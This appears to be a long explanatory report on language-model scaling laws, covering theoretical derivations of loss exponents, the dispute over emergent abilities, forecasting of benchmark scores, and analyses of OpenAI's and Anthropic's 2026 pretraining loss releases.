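The best candidate for a real prediction builds on an older idea about language. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg re-examined Claude Shannon's measurements of how predictable English text is. Each character is easier to predict given more of the preceding text, and Hilberg proposed that the benefit of extra context shrinks as a power law. If this holds at every length, longer contexts always contain something more to learn. That would be a fact about language, independent of any model. But Hilberg had little data, and applying his hypothesis to every length is itself an extrapolation.

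Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use a version of it to calculate the exponent for data:

1. The correlation between tokens that are n positions apart falls as n^(−β).
2. Random noise in an estimate from D tokens falls as D^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance n*, which grows as D^(1/(2β)).
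3. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its floor as n^(−γ). This is the step that comes from Hilberg.
4. Putting n* in place of n makes the reducible loss fall as D^(−γ/(2β)), so b = γ/(2β).

For example, if β were 1 and γ were 0.3, four times as much text would double the distance over which the model could use context, and b would be 0.15.

The researchers applied the formula to a collection of simple machine-written stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They calculated β from the text. There are far too many possible contexts to get γ by counting, so they trained models and measured how loss fell with context length. This gave 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. The resulting exponents closely matched the loss curves of two kinds of Transformer, especially those with longer contexts.

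Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the slope without adjusting any constant to fit it. They say that no earlier theory had predicted an exponent for a modern language model trained on natural text. The prediction still depends partly on training, since γ comes from trained models. It also applies only when data is the bottleneck, and it assumes that a model learns to use the context within its reach faster than that reach grows. A more demanding test would be to calculate b for a developer's own training text and publish it before the scaling runs begin.

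### Unknown stopping points

None of these theories has predicted where the power law for language will end. Sharma and Kaplan expect the range of model sizes it covers to grow exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, which suggests a long range for text but gives no figure. They also say the slope could change before loss reaches its floor. Data may vary slightly in extra directions, like the thickness of a pancake, that only very large models can resolve. Once a model has to resolve them, the effective dimension rises and the exponent falls. Nobody has measured the size of this extra variation for text, the number of skills K, or the number of hidden features M.

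The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues includes one limit that a developer could estimate. A model can read only a fixed number of previous tokens, called its context window. Once n* reaches the length of the window, more training text no longer lets the model use more context. A longer window postpones this limit, and if β were 1, doubling the window would allow four times as much training text before the limit is reached.

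## Benchmark studies of whether lower loss brings new abilities

A developer who knew the next model's loss exactly would still not know what the model could do. Researchers measure models' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Since 2022 they have disagreed about how well smaller models' results predict a larger model's benchmark scores, and part of the disagreement is about the scoring rules.

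### How a smooth loss can produce a jump in scores

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. The loss on each token is −ln p, so the success rate is e^(−10 × loss).

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Chance of a fully correct answer |
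|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The first step lowers the loss by about 0.59 and raises the success rate by 35 percentage points. The second step lowers the loss by less than 0.1 and raises the success rate by another 55 percentage points. On a test of 100 such questions, the weakest model would score zero about nine times out of ten, so a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability.

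The same thing happens if loss follows a power law. If each tenfold increase in model size halves the loss on these tokens, starting from 0.69, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 3%, then 18%, 42% and 65%. The first two scores alone give little to extrapolate from, although the losses already show a clear trend.

A scaling law predicts average loss, but the loss on the right answer to one question can behave differently, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out. On multiple-choice tests, the right option also has to be more probable than each wrong one. A model can raise its probability for the right option from 26% to 34% and still get the question wrong if it gives a wrong option 35%.

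### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases in which smaller models lacked an ability and larger ones had it. Many came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks. In their main comparison, they plotted the scores of five model families against training compute. The models usually saw a few solved examples before answering a new question.

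On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, GPT-3 models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero, and scores jumped at about that point. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

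Models took longer to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. GPT-3 and Chinchilla both scored at chance, and GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later beat chance without the architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested, so the earlier failures were poor evidence of how a larger model would perform.

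Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. They also measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks, and found that it fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. They recognised that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, but thought this was at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get every token of a long answer right.

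A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that emergent abilities appear mainly because of how tests are scored. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, performance on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly. After generating more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model beat chance on the all-or-nothing score.

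Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, which uses 39 scoring rules. The claimed emergent abilities appeared under only four of them, and more than 92% appeared under two: exact match, and picking the right option in a multiple-choice question. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used each rule. Their rescoring of LaMDA's answers is better evidence. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the options. They also created apparent jumps in simple image-processing networks by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

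Du and colleagues tested this explanation by training more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and evaluating them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

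The threshold stayed the same when the two exams were scored by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure. The Brier score, for which lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but it can improve even if a model has learned nothing about the subject. With four options, a model that picks one at random and is certain of it averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75.

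Each side was partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula explains the jumps in arithmetic scores, so a sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score doesn't show that the model changed suddenly. But some thresholds remain under smoother measures. In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues summarize the later work as showing that well-chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

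Wei and colleagues tied emergence to scale, though they noted that better data could lower the scale required. Du and colleagues tied it to loss, and a smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains on enough text. Once one model has crossed a threshold, a developer can use the loss curve to estimate when another model trained on the same data will cross it. But the loss threshold of 2.2 came from models that had already passed it, and nobody had derived it beforehand.

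A smoother measure also doesn't change what users need. An account number with one wrong digit is useless, even if the previous model got more digits wrong.

### Tasks that do not follow the trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often the relationship between loss and scores is regular enough to extrapolate. They re-examined published results on 46 tasks for models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, looking for a linear relationship between the score and a simple transformation of the loss. They found one for 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, changed direction, jumped, or got worse as the models improved.

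The 39% is not a general rate for language models. Some of the tasks with no trend may have been too hard for models of that size. Lourie and colleagues also counted jumps as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, even though a jump can be part of a smooth S-shaped curve.

Larger models do worse on some tasks, which researchers call inverse scaling. Better text prediction can cause this if a task rewards an unusual answer. For example, if the instructions ask for a famous proverb with a different last word, a model that knows the proverb better may be more likely to give the usual ending. A decline is no safer to extrapolate than an improvement, because performance on some tasks falls and then recovers as models grow.

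The effect of a training method can also reverse with scale. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which extra training on tasks phrased as instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and improved it only for models trained with around 10²³ operations.

### Forecasts from smaller training runs

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, as well as its loss. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate across a thousandfold increase in compute. The average followed a smooth trend, although performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

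Taking logarithms makes the trend easier to extrapolate. In the ten-token example, the logarithm of the success rate is −10 times the loss, so it follows a power law whenever the loss does. But the average logarithm doesn't determine the average pass rate. A model that solves each of two problems 9.5% of the time has nearly the same average logarithm as one that solves them 90% and 1% of the time, yet the second model's average pass rate is almost five times as high.

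Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, predicted an average over 17 tasks. They trained 104 models on three collections of web text, and their results are the ones that Lourie and colleagues re-examined. They first fitted a scaling law for loss, then related loss to the average share of wrong answers:

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

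where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Feeding the predicted loss into this formula gives a predicted share of wrong answers. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained with 20 times as much compute as all the runs used in the fit together, the prediction was off by 0.05% to 2.94% of the true value, depending on the training text.

Their predictions for single tasks were much worse. The predicted share of wrong answers was off by 26% to 82% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and by 5% to 29% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Misses in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, but averaging 17 independent misses of similar size would shrink them only about fourfold, so the 0.05% error in the average was probably partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest model out of the second fit, that error rose to 10.64%.

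Krajewski and colleagues left out loss and predicted accuracy from compute. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and, for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, fitted

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' but uses compute in place of model size. Formulas of this form can therefore help predict an apparent jump in accuracy, as well as explain how a smooth trend can produce one.

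They fitted the curves to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, the mathematical word problems. A more flexible curve with one break had a slightly larger average error, 2.5 points, but was more accurate on half of the benchmarks.

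These forecasts of single abilities are useful, but they extrapolate only a short distance. Krajewski and colleagues also found that extrapolation was reliable only above a compute threshold, which differed between tasks.

### Comparisons across many developers' models

Most researchers cannot train a series of large models, but they can test models that others have released. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models. For their main analysis, they collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, and looked for a few weighted sums of the scores that captured most of the differences between models. One sum accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and three for about 97%. They then predicted the success rate Q on a new task from the three sums, S₁ to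 S₃:

$$\ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} = \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha$$

Within a model family, the main sum rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Capability at the same compute differed between families, so compute alone predicted it poorly across families.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. They fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted how stronger ones would perform. Predictions using the three sums typically missed by 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 points for predictions using compute alone. With dozens of models on the chart, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. The earlier charts had only a few models per family, which made it hard to tell a jump from a steep curve.

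"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" published its fitted curves in May 2024, and its predictions held up four months later against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The paper also predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 from weaker models to within about 1.5 points on AgentBench, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks over many steps.

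These predictions show that abilities improve together in a regular way, including some that had seemed to appear suddenly. But they require the stronger model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already exist. To make them before training, a developer would first have to forecast those scores from compute, which adds another source of error.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score a developer could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. They used thousands of models, most of them trained further after pretraining, and drew a curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve was at 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

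They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Across all six, the curve was off by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The checks covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so they tested whether the relationship was stable over time, not whether it extends to larger amounts of compute.

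The relationship was not stable in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge exam, it rose from 15% to 52%. Models that had only been pretrained were close to the best attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics, so a forecast based on pretraining alone would have missed much of the progress in mathematics.

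### Why the results differ

The 39% figure and the accurate 17-task average come from the same collection of models. Lourie and colleagues counted all 46 tasks, while Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by ten points. Leaving out the harder tasks makes sense for comparing training methods, since a score at chance carries little information, but it also excludes abilities that have not appeared yet. Gadre and colleagues report that including tasks near chance did not invalidate their results, but a score that stays at chance is easy to predict until it starts to change.

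How well predictions work also depends on scoring and method. An average score can be predicted well even when the scores that make it up are predicted badly. Predicting in two steps can compound errors. When Krajewski and colleagues first estimated the loss on the correct answers and then converted it to accuracy, their average relative error was more than three times as large as when they predicted accuracy directly.

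Small differences in how a study is set up can change the shape of the curve relating scores to loss. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores improved steadily in one study but changed direction in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

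The training text makes a larger difference. *LLMs on the Line* (2025), by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, examined how training choices affect the relationship between a model's losses on different datasets. According to Lourie and colleagues' summary, models with the same pretraining data and loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, design, hyperparameters or tokenizer. Du and colleagues found the same for models of different sizes trained on the same data.

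When the data varies, loss can even be misleading about which model is better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of answering questions in conversation. Using the same models and test results, they found that RedPajama appeared to give better scores at the same loss when they measured loss on ordinary web text, but C4 appeared to do so when they measured it on computer code.

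Average loss also leaves out information that could help predict benchmark scores. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict scores on 66 tasks from a model's losses on individual tokens and its scores during the first fifth of training. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve relating average loss to score, even though they gave the curve the true future loss. The curve's errors were about four times as large on model families with different data and designs as on new runs of familiar models. A version of the network given the early scores but no losses still beat the curve on nine of ten main benchmarks.

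The studies also differ in how far they extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated to 6.7 times their largest fitted budget. OpenAI extrapolated a thousand times beyond its smaller models, but predicted only an average of logarithms. The starting point may matter more than the distance. In the ten-token example, a developer whose models have reached 3% and 18% can fit a curve that predicts 42% for the next one. If every model so far has scored zero, the probability that models assign to the correct answer may still show a trend, as it did in arithmetic. On MMLU, however, that probability also stayed flat until the loss fell below 2.2.

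## What leading developers' models show as training grows

Most public evidence on scaling comes from academic experiments and open models, because the companies that train the largest models rarely publish their losses. OpenAI released the pretraining losses of 13 of its models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December. Loss has kept falling at both companies, but both plot it against date rather than compute, so the data don't show whether it fell as a scaling law predicts.

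### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It had already used internal code for its GPT-4 forecast, and Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, describes the same approach for GPT-4.5. Private code largely avoids a problem with public benchmarks, whose questions leak into training data, so a model can score well because it has seen the answers.

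The figures are for base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column below gives e^(−L) for each loss L, which is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
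| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% |
| A model that produced major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |

The change from 40% to 47% looks modest for models that went from writing passable code to solving open mathematical problems, partly because nobody knows the loss floor for this text. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the release, reports that Pachocki acknowledges this and argues that a small fall could bring a large gain in intelligence when loss is already near the floor. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 48% of the reducible loss if the floor were 0.60, but only 25% if it were 0.30.

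Pachocki also matched levels of loss to abilities: fluent conversation at GPT-3.5's loss, effective step-by-step reasoning at GPT-4's, and major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics below 0.8. He made these matches after the models existed, so they do not count as successful predictions.

### The break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two joined straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

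The size of the break depends on how the lines are drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. The evidence for the break covers less than a year of releases.

Loss also fell unevenly during the slow period. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released within about a year of each other. At 0.022 a year, that drop would take more than three and a half years. The first line therefore averages an early drop with a long stretch in which the main models barely improved.

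OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, in February 2025. Zvi points out that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. Someone who counted only record lows in loss would therefore date part of the improvement to 2025 and treat the first part of the 2026 drop as a return to a level OpenAI had already reached.

Over the whole record, loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in a little over four years, or about 0.05 a year. That is more than twice METR's earlier rate and about a third of its later one. The best of the three rates for predicting the next few years depends on why the fall sped up.

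### Why a plot against date does not test a scaling law

Suppose that OpenAI's models had followed the formula L = E + KC^(−γ) exactly. The speed at which loss falls over time would then be

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \gamma\,(L-E)\,\frac{d\ln C}{dt}$$

The last factor is the growth rate of compute. On a logarithmic scale, if a developer's compute grows seven times as fast, loss falls seven times as fast, even though the scaling law hasn't changed. C can also stand for effective compute, which counts a better training method as extra computing power.

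For example, if the loss is 0.90, the floor is 0.60 and the exponent is an illustrative 0.15, a fall of 0.022 a year requires effective compute to grow about 1.6-fold a year, and a fall of 0.156 requires about 32-fold growth. A floor of 0.30 would produce the same chart, but the same falls would require only about 1.3-fold and 5.7-fold growth. A developer could plausibly sustain 5.7-fold growth for some time, but 32-fold growth only briefly.

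The chart could also look reassuring while the law was failing. If γ had dropped by half but OpenAI had doubled the growth rate of its compute, loss would have kept falling at the same speed. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need the compute behind each model and, ideally, the prediction OpenAI made before training it.

The record shows that developers had not run out of ways to lower pretraining loss substantially. Raschka draws this conclusion and says that pretraining in 2025 was "boring" but not finished, while reinforcement learning got most of the attention.

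### Why loss may have fallen faster

#### Delayed growth in pretraining

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, internally named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. He described GPT-5.5 in much the same way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

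According to gw, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied two years of accumulated research, and then used computing power that had since become available. The largest runs usually take an estimated three to four months. In gw's timeline, Spud and GPT-6.2 are five to six months apart, enough time for another such run.

This account fits the timing without assuming a new source of progress. It also implies that the rapid fall is temporary, since a developer can apply a backlog only once. But the evidence for it is indirect. Brockman was promoting a product, and gw relies on common industry beliefs about OpenAI's difficulties, not on published compute figures.

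#### Better methods and data

OpenAI may also have found ways to get more from the same compute. Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted by Zvi and speaking personally, thinks gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Such gains could come from the model's design, the training method or the data. Raschka gives the example of choosing how much code to include in the training data, which matters here because OpenAI measured loss on code.

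Better methods and delayed growth are hard to separate, because gw's backlog consists partly of better methods, but the difference matters for extrapolation. If most of the fall came from extra compute on an unchanged recipe, it would be evidence that the old scaling law still held. If most came from a new recipe, OpenAI would have moved to a different curve, and the older models would provide little evidence about its slope.

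#### AI help with research

Another possible explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that produces their successors. It would have the largest consequences, because each improvement could make the next arrive sooner, but the public evidence for it is weak. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually close access to one developer, but Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even people who saw all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

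Judging by Pachocki's account, AI help is unlikely to have been the main cause of the break at OpenAI. 杨 reports that Pachocki describes AI as starting to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and expects that an avalanche of fundamental advances could come as early as 2027. The break came in February 2026, when models were less capable than those he was describing.

Comparing the two companies also gives a reason for caution. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts that began in 2024, examines each developer's best scores on a general capability index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Some observers attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI coding agents, but nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024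 were too weak. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

That argument is about capability scores, so it doesn't explain a break in pretraining loss. But it shows how a change in one company's methods can look like a general acceleration when that company is in the lead.

#### Measurement error

The break could also come partly from how OpenAI measured loss. Zvi worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that lowered the total loss by 10% would show no change in loss per token. An uncorrected change could therefore have made the slow period after GPT-4 look slower than it was. It could not have caused a sudden fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers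 again.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Ord also points out that recent models train more heavily on code. Shifting the training mix towards code lowers a model's loss on code even if the model predicts other text no better.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides a partial check. In it, Ivanov measured the losses of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only text too new to be in the models' training data. Losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, which suggests that choosing code as the test text matters little. But OpenAI's training mix may have changed more than the mixes of the models he tested.

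#### What Anthropic's curve adds

Anthropic's results help distinguish between these explanations because they come from a different company and a different set of test texts. Techkoll reports that METR, in an update to its analysis, found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies' loss values are not directly comparable.

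An error in OpenAI's dataset could not have made Anthropic's curve fall faster, so measurement error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A backlog at OpenAI would explain why its curve breaks more sharply than Anthropic's, since Anthropic had kept improving, but not why Anthropic also sped up. That points to a cause the companies share, such as more computing power, similar advances in method or more capable AI assistants. Most likely, OpenAI caught up after a delay and a shared cause added to the fall, but the records are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

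### Why capability scores show no matching break

If lower loss makes models more capable, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls should also show up in measures of capability. Techkoll reports that METR looked for a matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and its own METR Capability Index, which each combine many tests into one score, and found none.

The capability scores had already begun rising faster in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat for most of that faster period.

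Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to earlier models, predicted the scores of later ones, and repeated this as it added models. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

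The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can automatically check answers and reward correct ones. The acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

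METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the mismatch on 5 December 2026, in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They think models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens to solve a problem. Pretraining loss captures only the first difference. The capability indexes capture both, because models can write at length before they answer.

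On this view, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of output tokens in 2024 and 2025, and mainly in prediction in 2026. Capability scores could then rise along a fairly straight line throughout, but only if one kind of progress slowed at about the time the other sped up. That would be a surprising coincidence if the two were independent, but less surprising if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining.

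Researchers could test this explanation by having old and new models answer the same questions without written reasoning. If it is right, scores should be nearly flat through 2025 and then rise sharply in 2026. If the scores show no break either, the fall in loss on OpenAI's code may have mattered less for general ability than its size suggests.

### Progress at the same loss

GPT-4o and o3 show how much a developer can improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, both in the period when the losses of its main models hardly changed. Yet o3 was far better at mathematics and programming, because OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. The best ECI score rose from 137 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, to 147 for o3 in seven months.

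*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on levels of loss they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main reservation about loss as a measure of progress is that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss, so a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable.

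Ivanov estimated how much progress happens this way. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and fitted a simple formula:

$$\text{ECI} = \alpha + \beta L + \delta t$$

L is the loss of the base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and t is the release date of the finished model. The constant δ is the yearly gain in capability among models with the same base loss. It is estimated at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

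The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and the result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on other text. The result varied more when he restricted the sample, for example to models from one developer, though 52% stayed within the margin of error each time. He is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

Both shares of the estimate combine scaling with other causes. The 48% associated with lower loss includes better data and methods as well as larger runs. The 52% includes developers' growing use of compute for reinforcement learning, which is also a form of scaling. The release date in the formula is a proxy for everything that changed over time apart from base loss, and 19 models are too few to separate those changes.

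Ord has argued that this second form of scaling gives poor returns. In a 2025 essay, he compared two charts OpenAI published for o1, its first large reasoning model. In both charts, scores on a mathematics exam rose with the logarithm of compute, but they rose about half as fast with compute used for reinforcement learning as with compute used to answer each question. Reinforcement learning compute would therefore have to increase about 10,000-fold to raise scores as much as a 100-fold increase in the compute used to answer.

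Developers could make increases of that kind at first because reinforcement learning started out using so little compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying that amount by 100 only about doubles the total compute used for training. Multiplying it by 100 again makes the total about 50 times larger. The rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 may therefore have been partly a one-time benefit of bringing reinforcement learning up to the scale of pretraining.

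Ord's estimate comes from one model and one kind of exam, and results depend on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues found that larger models, larger batches and longer answers could raise the level at which reinforcement learning stops helping. Developers have also improved their methods since o1. Still, Ord's argument is a reason not to extend the capability trend of those years just by assuming that spending will keep growing at the same rate.

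### The reported slowdown of 2024 and 2025

Many observers concluded in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining had stopped improving models. They had noticed something real in OpenAI's record, which stayed nearly flat for almost three years after GPT-4. On Zvi's reading, that stretch ended only with GPT-5.3.

GPT-4.5 is the best evidence that larger models were still achieving lower loss. It had a clearly lower loss than OpenAI's other models of the time, and OpenAI's later models took more than a year to match it. Many people took its release as a sign of diminishing returns because it was so large yet seemed only modestly better than cheaper models. But its disappointing reception is better evidence about how loss relates to useful ability, and about what customers would pay for, than about the loss curve.

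GPT-4.5 also competed with models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. A stronger base model with little later training can therefore do worse on hard problems than a weaker one with a lot of it.

However, one model is not enough to establish that the scaling law held, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute or the loss it expected. If the model used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and removed 30% of the reducible loss, it was on the illustrative curve with an exponent of 0.15. If it removed only 15%, its loss would still have been a record low, but the exponent would have fallen to about 0.07, and the next halving of reducible loss would take far more compute than planned.

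The loss of Anthropic's models kept falling while that of OpenAI's main models stayed flat, which suggests that the plateau was not industry-wide. OpenAI's difficulty therefore looks more like a failure to carry out or deploy larger training runs than a general limit on what such runs can achieve. Such failures still matter for forecasting progress, because a loss curve fitted to small runs cannot predict that a developer will spend two years getting its next large run to work.

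## Forecasts made before the results and how they fared

Besides the scaling curves, we can look at how well people predicted what larger models would do. If forecasters who reasoned from small models were usually right, that is some reason to trust similar reasoning about the next model. But a forecast only counts as evidence if someone wrote it down before the result. Several of the most famous ones date from after May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, or survive only as recollections.

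### Written before GPT-3

In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a study of how error falls as training data grows. They trained models for translation, text prediction, image classification and speech recognition on datasets that varied in size by a factor of 100 to 1,000. In all four fields, error fell as a power law once there was enough data for the models to do better than guessing. For word prediction, the exponent was about 0.066, so doubling the text cut the loss by 4.5%, and halving the loss would have taken about 36,000 times as much text.

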